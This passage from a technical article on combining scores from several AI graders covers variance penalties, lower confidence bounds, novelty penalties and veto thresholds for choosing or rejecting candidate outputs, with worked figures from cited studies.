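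Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small panels, because a few scores give little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. But even the variance is hard to estimate. With normally distributed scores, its typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five graders. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 graders. A variance penalty on a panel of five therefore depends largely on chance, which may be why it has rarely beaten the mean by much.

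The paper by Hahami and colleagues is purely theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested the full formula against the three simpler rules in best-of-N selection. It also leaves open how to set β, which controls how cautious the formula is, for this use. In reinforcement learning, they set β equal to the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Best-of-N selection has no such penalty, so a developer would have to choose β by testing it on candidates of known quality.

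## When does a lower confidence bound choose better than the mean?

A lower confidence bound chooses better than the mean when some candidates' scores are much less reliable than others' and the unreliable scores tend to be too high. The bound deducts more from less certain scores. Researchers call this pessimism. It is meant to counter the winner's curse, which is worse for poorly measured candidates because their scores can be too high by a wider margin.

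Suppose each candidate's score differs from its true quality by at most a known amount, called the candidate's uncertainty.

1. The chosen candidate's quality is at least its own lower bound.
2. That bound is at least as high as the best candidate's lower bound, because the rule picks the highest one.
3. The best candidate's lower bound is at most two uncertainties below its quality, one for the possible error in its score and one for the deduction.

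Selecting by the lower confidence bound loses at most twice the uncertainty in the best candidate's score. Selecting by the mean can lose the best candidate's uncertainty plus the chosen candidate's, and the chosen candidate may be the one measured least accurately. If the best candidate's score is accurate to within 0.5 points and a bad candidate's only to within 4, selecting by the lower bound can lose at most 1 point, while selecting by the mean can lose 4.5.

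### Equal uncertainty changes nothing

If every candidate has the same uncertainty, the bound subtracts the same amount from every score and ranks them as the mean does. With a panel of equally noisy graders, the bound does slightly worse than the mean because s varies by chance, as described earlier.

Uncertainty often differs because some candidates have been tested more than others. Suppose a new prompt gets 14 of 16 test questions right (87.5%) and the current prompt gets 210 of 256 right (82.0%), with standard errors of 8.3 and 2.4 points. The new prompt has the higher mean, but with z = 1.96 its lower bound is 71.3%, compared with 77.3% for the current prompt. The current prompt has the higher lower bound for any z above 0.93.

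The lower bound isn't always better, though. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study how to choose one option using a fixed set of past measurements, when some options have been measured more often than others. They prove that the lower bound, the mean and even the upper bound have the same worst-case loss, apart from a logarithmic factor. The lower bound does well if at least one good option has many measurements. The upper bound does well under a stricter condition, that all the options worse than some good one have many measurements. In simulations with 100 options, the lower bound did best when the measurements were concentrated on a good option, and the upper bound did best when the near-best options had few measurements.

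Xiao and colleagues also compare the rules when a random subset of the N options has unlimited measurements and the rest have one each. The lower bound has a better guarantee than the upper bound with probability at least 1 − 1/N, and a similar argument applies to the mean. This favors the lower bound when a developer knows nothing about which candidates got the most testing.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

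A developer can estimate uncertainty from how much the graders' scores differ, from how much one grader's scores vary when it scores the same candidate repeatedly, or from how different the candidate is from those the grader was trained on.

The spread among graders gives the usual s/√k, which is too small when the graders share errors. Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ. The mean then has variance σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k). But s²/k averages only σ²(1−ρ)/k, because a shared error moves all the scores together and doesn't spread them out. The true variance is larger than the estimate by a factor of

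$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates these correlations for juries of language models on LLMBar, a set of response pairs. They were 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of MiniMax models. These are correlations between wrong verdicts, not numerical scores, but they give a sense of scale. With five graders and ρ = 0.7, the factor is 12.7, so the true standard error is about 3.6 times s/√k. With normal errors, an interval of 1.96 standard errors would contain the true quality only about 39% of the time. (With independent graders it would be 88%, not 95%, because s from five scores is itself imprecise.)

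This is a serious fault for threshold acceptance, where the level of the bound matters, but less serious for best-of-N selection. If ρ is the same for every candidate, s/√k is always too small by the same factor, and a larger z corrects it. But no value of z helps with an exploit that fools all the graders equally, because the deduction is then close to zero.

Repeated scoring by one grader has the same weakness, but more severely. Suppose a wordy answer has a true quality of 6, and a judge overrates it by an average of 2 points, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. After four readings, the average is about 8 and the lower bound, with z = 1.96, is about 7.0. After a hundred readings, the bound is about 7.8. More readings narrow the interval around the wrong number, which moves the bound further above the true quality.

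*CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variation in judges' scores into systematic bias and random noise, which requires more than one judge. Changing something irrelevant, such as the order of two responses, can also expose a bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested. Some of those changes may be random, but repeated scoring in a fixed order would miss any real effect of position. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting bias with a human-labeled calibration set.

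Distance from the training data doesn't depend on disagreement between graders, so it can flag a candidate that every grader overrates if the candidate is unusual. It also works with one grader. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower bound for best-of-N selection from the statistical uncertainty in a reward model's fitted parameters. Such calculations assume that the model has the right form, which is doubtful for a large neural network, but a cruder measure of unfamiliarity avoids that assumption.

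### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where programs explore better if they get a reward for reaching situations they can't predict. Here, an answer loses points for being unpredictable. The method has three steps:

1. The first ten layers of a reward model turn each answer into a long list of numbers. These layers stay fixed.
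2. A second, simpler network learns to predict those numbers from the answer. Its training examples are up to 5,000 ordinary answers from the language model, with no labels for quality.
3. At selection time, the squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty. The rule subtracts a multiple of it from the reward model's score and keeps the answer with the highest result.

The prediction error is small for answers like the training examples and larger for answers unlike them. Calculating it takes about as much compute as scoring the answer with the reward model.

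In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers per problem. The reward model was one from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). The second network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but the tests also included harder math (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The figures are percentages of correct answers, first at the best pool size for each method and then at N = 512:

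| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty improves accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares the combined method's result at its best pool size with the reward model's result at N = 512.

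More surprisingly, the penalty alone beats the combination on both of the harder sets. A lower confidence bound is supposed to correct a useful score, but here the score did more harm than good. Ignoring the reward model would have been enough to avoid its collapse to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, but the penalty also did better than a random choice. The pool sizes included N = 1, which amounts to choosing at random, so a random choice can't have scored above 17.3%. The penalty scored 22.1%, which means that typical answers were correct more often than randomly chosen ones.

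Part of this gain may come from following format instructions rather than from better reasoning. One problem asked for the average number of birds seen per day over a week, including 50 in total on the first two days. The reward model ranked higher an answer that counted 50 on each of those days and got 64.29. The penalty ranked higher the correct answer, 40, which also ended in the required format. According to the paper, on easy problems the penalty filters out answers that ignore the format, even when most answers contain the right number.

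Other tests varied the weight λ, which runs from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. (The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results.) Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's layers did much worse, reaching 74.9% at best. The most elaborate predictors had about half the prediction error of the simple ones but slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted well on strange answers.

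### What the theorem assumes

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that pessimistic selection beats best-of-N selection in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both its true quality and the grader's score are weighted sums of those numbers. The training answers vary only along certain familiar directions. True quality depends only on these directions, and the grader weights them correctly, but it also gives weight to other directions that don't affect quality. The penalty is roughly how far an answer lies outside the familiar directions.

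Under these assumptions, best-of-N selection achieves a fixed share of the possible gain, whatever the pool size. If the spurious part of the score varies as much as true quality, that share is 1/√2, or 71%. With a large enough λ, the pessimistic rule's loss is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on N. The best quality in the pool grows approximately as √(2 ln N), so the loss becomes negligible by comparison as N increases.

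The pool may have to be very large before the penalty helps. Suppose the spurious part again varies as much as true quality, and λ has the smallest value the theorem allows. If there is only one unfamiliar direction, the penalty cancels the spurious part whenever that part is positive, and the rule achieves at least 79% of the possible gain with 16 candidates. But if there are 100 equally variable unfamiliar directions and the grader wrongly uses only one, the distance depends mostly on the 99 harmless ones, so the penalty is mainly noise. The rule then achieves about 63% of the possible gain for pools of up to a few hundred candidates, which is worse than using no penalty.

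The theorem's setting differs from the experiments in two other ways. First, best-of-N selection improves with every increase in N, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the declines in the table. Second, the theorem assumes that the training answers contain none of the features that mislead the grader. In the experiments, the same language model wrote the training answers and the candidates, so a misleading feature that is common in the model's ordinary answers would look familiar and get little or no penalty.

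### Limiting how often a rare answer wins

A developer can also be pessimistic without estimating each candidate's uncertainty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the grader is accurate on typical answers, with a root-mean-square error of ε over all the language model's answers. Even if ε is small, the grader can make large errors on rare answers. If one in every N answers is overrated by ε√N, these answers contribute (1/N) × Nε² = ε² to the mean squared error. A pool of N answers contains at least one of them about 63% of the time, and best-of-N selection will then probably pick one.

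Their guarantee for best-of-N selection therefore has two parts. Apart from constant factors, the loss is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where R is the top of the scoring scale and C measures how hard it is to find a good answer. If 5% of the model's answers are good and the aim is to match a typical one of them, C is 20. The first part shrinks as the pool grows, and the second part grows. Even at the best N, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection can't do better in general. A grader ten times as accurate would cut the loss by a factor of only 4.6. The best possible method would cut it by a factor of ten.

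They achieve that rate by choosing with some randomness. Their method sets a cutoff and selects each answer above it with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the average excess across all answers equals a caution setting, β, with answers below the cutoff counted as having zero excess. For scores of 2, 5, 6 and 9, β = 1 gives a cutoff of 5.5, so the method selects the 9 with probability 7/8 and the 6 with probability 1/8. With β = 4, the cutoff drops to 1.5 and the method selects the 9 only about 47% of the time.

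This limits rare exploits because an answer's chance of being selected still depends on how often the model writes it. On a scale of 0 to 10 with an average score of 5 and β = 1, the cutoff is at least 4, so no answer can be selected more than six times as often as the model writes it. An exploit that appears once in a thousand answers is selected at most 0.6% of the time, however large the pool. Best-of-N selection from 12,500 answers would almost always pick the exploit if it got the top score.

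The pessimistic method's advantage is clear in theory but modest in experiments. Huang and colleagues tested the language model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models on three sets of problems, using pools of 8,192 answers and the best β for each case. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with a weak OASST reward model, where best-of-N selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the Llama-based reward model, best-of-N selection was slightly ahead on all three sets. According to their theory, best-of-N selection should do nearly as well on problems with simply right or wrong answers if N is well chosen.

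### Setting z on labelled candidates

The main objection to pessimism, as to strict rules generally, is that it discards good candidates because they are new. A correct proof by an unusual method may confuse the graders, look nothing like the training answers, and have had little testing, so all three estimates of uncertainty count against it. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative to select better answers that are slightly unusual. The paper's own penalty is open to the same objection, because it applies to every unfamiliar answer.

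The lower bound is a candidate's score minus z standard errors, and z need not be large. The usual 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, which wasn't designed for choosing among candidates. Suppose quality varies normally across candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and errors average zero. One candidate's score has a standard error of 0.45 and another's has 0.89. The best estimate of quality shrinks each score toward the pool's average, keeping 83% of the first candidate's lead over the average and 56% of the second's. If the first scores 1.2 above average, the second has to score 1.8 above average to have the same estimated quality. With that gap of 0.6, their lower bounds are equal when z is about 1.3. If the first scores 2.4 above average, the right z is about 2.7. Top scores are higher in larger pools, so larger pools need a larger z.

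Real errors don't average zero, so it's better to choose z using candidates of known quality. Suppose a developer has labelled the leading candidates for six prompts. For each prompt, the candidate with the highest mean has a rival with a lower mean and a smaller standard error. The choice switches to the rival when z exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in standard errors.

| Prompt | Highest mean (SE) | Its quality | Rival's mean (SE) | Its quality | Switches at z = |
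|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (1.2) | 4 | 7.6 (0.4) | 7 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.8 (1.0) | 5 | 7.2 (0.4) | 7 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8.4 (0.9) | 9 | 7.5 (0.3) | 7 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 7.5 (0.8) | 6 | 7.3 (0.3) | 7 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 8.2 (1.1) | 8 | 6.7 (0.5) | 6 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 7.9 (0.7) | 8 | 7.6 (0.3) | 7 | 0.75 |

Selecting by the mean (z = 0) gives an average quality of 6.67. The average rises to 7.33 at z = 0.6 and 7.50 at z = 1.25, then falls to 7.17 at z = 1.96 and 6.83 at z = 3. The best range for z is 1.0 to 1.5, so the developer might pick 1.25. The uncertain candidate was better on prompts 3 and 5, and z = 1.25 still selects it on both.

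The apparent gain of 0.83 points is too high because z was chosen to do best on the same prompts used to measure the gain, which is another winner's curse. The developer can check this by leaving out one prompt at a time, finding the range of z that works best on the other five, and applying the midpoint of that range to the prompt left out. The average quality is then 6.83, only 0.17 higher than when selecting by the mean. Six prompts are too few to estimate the gain precisely. At z = 1.25, its standard error is about 0.6, and reducing that to 0.15 would take about 100 prompts.

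Khalaf and colleagues use a similar one-time calibration, HedgeTune, to set the pool size or the amount of randomness in selection. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one peak as those settings change, which makes the best value easy to find. The proof doesn't cover z, and in the example average quality drops from 7.33 to 7.17 between z = 0.75 and z = 1 before reaching its maximum, so it's safer to try the whole range. The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in *From Curiosity to Caution* varied by only about a point for λ between 0.6 and 1, and Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked.

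Calibration addresses the objection about novelty only if the labelled set includes good novel candidates. If such a candidate is the best one on 2% of prompts, a set of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including no such prompt, and the calibrated z will then be too large. The developer can use a larger set without labelling all of it, by scoring every prompt with the graders and labelling only those where different reasonable values of z select different candidates. The other prompts don't affect the choice of z.

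## How many graders should it take to reject a candidate?

A panel of k graders can reject a candidate when at least m of them vote to reject it. Setting m to 1 gives every grader a veto, setting it to k requires a unanimous vote to reject, and minority vetoes and majority votes fall in between. The best m depends on how reliably the graders recognise good and bad candidates, how common bad candidates are, and how serious each kind of mistake is. It can be 2 for one panel of 14 graders and 13 for another.

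### Deriving the threshold

Suppose every grader has true-positive rate p and true-negative rate q, and the graders err independently. A share b of the candidates is bad. The loss is A for accepting a bad candidate and R for rejecting a good one.

1. A bad candidate is q/(1−p) times as likely as a good one to draw a rejection from any given grader, and (1−q)/p times as likely to draw an approval.
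2. If a candidate has r rejections and k − r approvals, the odds that it is bad are therefore
$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{q}{1-p}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1-q}{p}\right)^{k-r}.$$
3. Rejecting the candidate is the cheaper choice when those odds exceed R/A.

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the condition for rejection:

$$r > \frac{k\ln\frac{p}{1-q} + \ln\frac{(1-b)R}{bA}}{\ln\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}.$$

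The best m is the smallest whole number above the right-hand side. (The formula assumes that graders do better than chance, which means p + q is more than 1.)

If p equals q, the term with k is exactly half the panel. A majority vote is therefore right when graders recognise good and bad candidates equally well and the costs and the mix of candidates also balance. Lenient graders, with p above q, need a threshold below half, and strict graders need one above half. The term with b, R and A doesn't grow with k, so the costs matter less in a large panel.

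The five graders in the earlier example approve 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. If the stakes are balanced, it takes a majority of them to reject a candidate (m = 3). Two rejections are enough if accepting a bad candidate is more than about 1.4 times as bad as missing a good one.

### Fourteen lenient graders

Language-model judges tend to approve too much. Most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested approved more than 96% of valid feedback on students' programs but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Suppose 14 independent graders each approve 96% of good candidates and 75% of bad ones. A bad candidate then gets 3.5 rejections on average, and a good one gets 0.56. A majority vote rejects a candidate only if at least seven graders do, so it accepts nearly every candidate.

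The table gives the results for different thresholds. The third column is for the case where an exploit makes one grader approve every bad candidate. The last column counts both kinds of mistake, without the exploit, in a pool of 1,000 candidates. In that pool, 75 candidates are bad, which is about the share in Jain and colleagues' data.

| Rejections needed | Bad rejected | Bad rejected, one grader exploited | Good rejected | Mistakes per 1,000 |
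|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 43.5% | 404 |
| 2 | 89.9% | 87.3% | 10.6% | 106 |
| 3 | 71.9% | 66.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 41.6% | 0.2% | 41 |
| 5 | 25.8% | 20.6% | 0.02% | 56 |
| 7 (majority) | 3.8% | 2.4% | under 0.001% | 72 |

The majority vote is only slightly better than accepting every candidate, which would make 75 mistakes. If accepting a bad candidate is as bad as rejecting a good one, the best threshold is three rejections. It would be two if half the pool were bad, but here there are about 12 good candidates for every bad one, so a threshold of two would reject too many good ones.

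A single-grader veto or a majority vote is justified only when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. In this pool, two rejections becomes the best threshold when accepting a bad candidate does more than 6 times as much harm as missing a good one, and a single-grader veto becomes best when it does 49 times as much. A majority vote makes sense only if missing a good candidate does at least 670 times as much harm as accepting a bad one.

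One exploited grader makes little difference in a panel this large. When it takes three graders to reject a candidate, the exploit lowers the share of bad candidates caught by about five percentage points.

### A veto by four of 14 judges

The main evidence on real judges comes from Jain and colleagues, who had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs from a high-school Python course. Each model then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items.

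A veto by four judges rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The calculation above predicts quite different rejection rates for invalid feedback, 47.9% for the veto and 3.8% for the majority vote. The judges often made the same mistakes. The paper gives both 26% and 29% as the share of invalid items that every judge missed, whereas that share would be under 2% if the judges were independent.

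The paper's main measure, however, is how accurately a rule estimates each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid, rather than how well the rule sorts good feedback from bad. Jain and colleagues compared the share of feedback that a rule accepted with the share that the experts marked as valid, and reported the largest difference across the six models. After they repaired gaps in the data, this maximum error was 2.8 percentage points for the veto by four and 4.8 for the majority vote.

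A rule can estimate precision well and still sort valid feedback from invalid badly, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances offset each other in the total. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid, the veto by four, at its reported error rates, wrongly rejects about 42 valid pieces and wrongly accepts about 52 invalid ones. It therefore accepts about 935, which puts estimated precision at 93.5%, one percentage point above the true 92.5%. A rule that rejected 75 pieces at random would estimate precision exactly but would be useless for choosing among them.

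The veto by four looks much weaker as a filter. It rejects 42 valid items to remove 23 invalid ones, which raises the valid share of what remains from 92.5% to 94.5%. If both mistakes are equally harmful, accepting everything would be better, with 75 mistakes instead of 94. The veto is worth using only when accepting an invalid item does at least 1.8 times as much harm as losing a valid one. That may well be true of feedback for students, who can't easily tell when feedback is wrong.

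Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they needed labelled data to find the best threshold. Choosing the m with the smallest error also introduces the winner's curse, so the 2.8 points may be optimistic.

### Missing verdicts

Missing verdicts hurt the majority vote far more than the veto. With 9.7% of the verdicts missing, the majority vote's maximum error was 14.8 points, not much better than the worst single judge's 17.6. The veto's maximum error on the same data was 4.4 points, according to an appendix. Repairing the data cut the missing share to 3.5% and the majority vote's maximum error to 4.8 points.

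The 14.8-point error must have come from rejecting valid feedback. The least precise of the six models was right 86.5% of the time, so even accepting all its feedback would have overstated its precision by only 13.5 points. The majority vote required eight recorded approvals, and many valid items apparently had fewer.

Verdicts missing at random would not have caused this. If each judge approves 96% of valid items and 9.7% of verdicts go missing independently, only about one valid item in a thousand gets fewer than eight approvals. The missing verdicts must have been concentrated on the same items, which fits how they went missing. The program matched each verdict to a piece of feedback by its text and line number, and feedback on a range such as lines 2–3 could break the match for several judges at once.

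The veto did well here partly because it treats a missing verdict as an approval, which is a good guess when more than nine items in ten are valid. In a pool of mostly bad candidates, the same default would accept many of them.

### Choosing the threshold from labels

Because real votes are correlated, a developer with labelled candidates shouldn't rely on the formula. It's better to group the candidates by their number of rejections and measure the share of bad candidates in each group, which doesn't require assuming independence. If accepting a bad candidate and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the rule should reject any group in which more than half the candidates are bad. In the lenient example, about 14% of the candidates with exactly two rejections are bad, and about 57% of those with exactly three, so the threshold should be three rejections. If accepting a bad candidate is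 four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the cutoff for the share of bad candidates drops from one half to one fifth.

Measuring a true-negative rate requires enough bad candidates. When 7.5% of the pool is bad, a random sample of 200 labeled candidates includes only about 15 bad ones. A true-negative rate of 31% measured on those 15 has a standard error of 12 points, and getting that down to 5 points takes about 1,100 labels.

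If the candidates are whole models or pipelines, a developer can estimate each one's precision without deciding on individual outputs. A judge approves a share P = gp + (1−g)(1−q) of a model's outputs, where g is the model's precision, so

$$g = \frac{P - (1-q)}{p+q-1}.$$

For a judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25 who approves 94% of a model's outputs, g is about 90%. The divisor is only 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of g by nearly five points.

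Jain and colleagues fit this relation to all 14 judges and 14 models at once, and use the labelled feedback to estimate the judges' rates. With five labelled models, the maximum error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. With one labelled model, the method was about as good as the best vote, and with none its error was 15.8 points. The method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model's feedback, which is doubtful. If the veto's combined rates were the same for every model, the veto would have overstated the precision of the least precise model by about 5 points, more than the reported maximum of 2.8.

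### Graders that reject too much

When graders are too strict rather than too lenient, it should take many rejections to turn a candidate down. Suppose 14 graders each approve 25% of good candidates and 4% of bad ones. A good candidate then gets 3.5 approvals on average and a bad one 0.56, and a majority vote accepts only about 1% of the good candidates. With balanced stakes, the best rule accepts any candidate with at least two approvals, so at least 13 of the 14 graders must reject a candidate to turn it down.

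In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used graders like these to judge furnished rooms and posters designed by AI. They had GPT-5.4 write 50 short checking programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as a bedroom with matching nightstands placed symmetrically. Each program could approve a layout, reject it or abstain. GPT-5.4 saw about ten layouts that a user had labelled. On 23 of the 26 tasks, fewer than half of the available layouts were good, so the labelled ones included few good examples, and many of the programs rejected good layouts.

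They compared a majority vote among the programs that didn't abstain with three rules that learn from data. The first uses only the program that did best on the labelled layouts, the second weights the programs using a logistic regression fitted to those labels, and the third is Weaver, a 2025 method that estimates each grader's true-positive and true-negative rates, partly from how the graders agree and disagree on unlabelled candidates. They measured each rule by its F1 score, which is high only if the rule accepts most good layouts and few bad ones.

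| Rule | Average F1, 13 room tasks | Average F1, 13 poster tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Best single program | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The averages don't show how the majority vote fails. It was the best rule on 8 of the 26 tasks, but on two poster tasks it scored 0.06 and 0.20, while the best single program scored 0.95 and 0.96. On the four tasks where the programs approved fewer than a third of the good layouts on average, it came last or second to last. None of the four rules was a plain vote with a lower threshold for acceptance, which would have been the simplest remedy and a useful comparison.

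The weights in a method like Weaver come from the same reasoning as the threshold. When graders differ, each rejection should count for ln(q/(1−p)) and each approval for ln(p/(1−q)), using that grader's own rates. The strictest judge in the programming study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback but also 16.2% of valid feedback, so its rejection multiplies the odds that an item is bad by 3.3. A rejection from a lenient judge that approves 96% of good items and rejects 25% of bad ones multiplies those odds by 6.25, because that judge so rarely rejects anything good.

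Zhang and colleagues also tested the selected layouts, which Jain and colleagues did not do with feedback. On five room tasks, a program generated up to ten layouts, stopping when the Weaver rule accepted one, and a person then checked the result. The person accepted 65.6% of these layouts, compared with 40.8% when a single GPT-5.4 judge decided and 23.4% with no checking. The Weaver rule did better even though it gave the generator only a verdict, while the single judge also explained what was wrong. On one task every run used all ten attempts, yet the person accepted all 25 final layouts, so the Weaver rule was probably still rejecting good ones.

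A judge can be lenient on one task and strict on another. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had language models check whether long research reports and records of coding sessions met specific requirements. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but permissive about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive about coding but strict about facts and formatting in reports. Telling the judges to accept only explicit and complete compliance also changed the average of their true-positive and true-negative rates on coding, by between −9.2 and +11.8 points depending on the model. A developer who changes the judge, the prompt or the task should therefore choose m again.

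### Counting approvals in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection doesn't need a threshold. If the graders are equally accurate and independent, each extra approval makes a candidate more likely to be good, whatever the values of p and q. The best choice is therefore the candidate with the most approvals, whether the panel is lenient or strict and however harmful each type of error is.

Lifshitz and colleagues tested this with graders built from two inexpensive models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They wrote 20 graders, which differed in the model, in what they checked and in how they checked it, and picked a subset for each subject using separate validation questions. Eight language models each wrote 16 answers per question. The comparison with a single grader used a reward model with 8 billion parameters that led its size class on a public benchmark. Averaged over the eight models,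 the percentages of correct answers were:

| Questions | Most approvals | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition math) | 62.1 | 59.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 62.2 | 57.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.3 | 73.4 |

The gain is a few points on two subjects and nothing on the others. The paper's larger figures, up to 10% for large models and 20% for small ones, come from comparing approval counting with no selection. Approval counting's advantage may grow with the number of candidates, though. With 256 answers to each MATH question from Gemini-1.5-Flash, it reached 69%, while the reward model levelled off at around 61%.

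Graders can also vote by solving the problem themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave each problem to three models from different companies without showing them the candidates, which were 12 answers from a fourth model, Qwen3-235B. Each candidate got one vote from each of the three models whose own answer matched it, and the candidate with the most votes won.

The gains over a single grader were larger here, but the single grader was a weak one, Qwen3-235B scoring its own answers from 0 to 10. The jury picked a correct answer on 72.6% of olympiad problems, compared with 62.2% for the single grader, and on 35.9% of GPQA questions, compared with 26.3%. On MMLU-Pro the gap was only 2.3 points. The jury also led AceMath, a specialised math reward model with 72 billion parameters, by one point on a set of 500 math problems, which could be chance. It led AceMath by 5.6 points on GPQA, but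 AceMath was not trained on science. So the evidence that a jury is better than a model grading its own answers is stronger than the evidence that it is better than a good single grader.

Weighting each juror's vote by its accuracy changed the results by at most 1.1 points, and Liu concludes that unweighted voting is the right rule. This was a weak test because, with three jurors, weighting can change a majority decision only if one juror's vote outweighs the other two combined. Weights could matter far more among the 50 programs of Zhang and colleagues, some of which rejected nearly everything. Liu also notes that a jury doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal.

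Liu's data also allow a direct comparison of two thresholds. Four models answered each question, and the rule accepted their most common answer either only if all four agreed or if at least three did. One dissenter was therefore enough to reject an answer under the first threshold, while the second required two. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Liu reports.

| Questions | All four agree: right, wrong | At least three agree: right, wrong | Extra right answers per extra wrong one |
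|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 423, 2 | 464, 7 | 8 |
| OlympiadBench | 333, 27 | 430, 54 | 3.6 |
| GPQA | 20, 6 | 43, 19 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 337, 143 | 434, 343 | 0.5 |

On MATH-500, requiring two dissenters instead of one to reject an answer is better unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. On MMLU-Pro, the same change lets in two wrong answers for each extra right one. The models were often wrong on those questions, and with a fixed list of options, they often picked the same wrong one. The same four models therefore need a different threshold for each kind of question.

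### Asking the same judge again

Repeated votes from one judge, like repeated scores, remove only random error, so they are worth less than votes from several judges.

Suppose a judge rejects 70% of bad candidates on a single reading. It rejects four fifths of them on 85% of readings and the rest on only 10%. The table compares a majority vote over repeated readings by this judge with a majority vote among different judges who each reject 70% of bad candidates independently.

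| Votes | Bad rejected, one judge repeated | Bad rejected, different judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 78% | 84% |
| 15 | 80% | 95% |

Repeated voting can't take the judge past 80%, and five votes achieve most of the possible gain. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with six models. Repeated voting helped on research reports and helped more on coding, and most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

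The last column is too optimistic because real judges aren't independent, but they do make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. In Liu's tests, the correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

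The effect on accuracy is less consistent. When the number of votes and the voters' average accuracy were held equal, different models beat repeated answers by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Lifshitz and colleagues compared their varied graders with the same number of votes from the best single grader. On MMLU-Pro, the varied graders were ahead for all four answer-writing models, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On GPQA, they were ahead for three of the four but 6 points behind for Gemini-1.5-Pro. Their GPQA test had only 100 questions, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

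Counting graders rather than readings matters most for a minority veto. If three votes are enough to reject a candidate and the developer counts three readings from one grader as three votes, that grader can veto a candidate alone. A fault in its judgment will then eliminate good candidates, just as it would under a single-grader veto. The developer should combine each grader's readings into one verdict before counting votes.

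## What if the graders check different requirements?

When several graders measure the same quality and disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong. In *Autorubric* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged research reports against the same written criteria and agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts. Where they disagreed, one of them was mistaken or the criterion was unclear.

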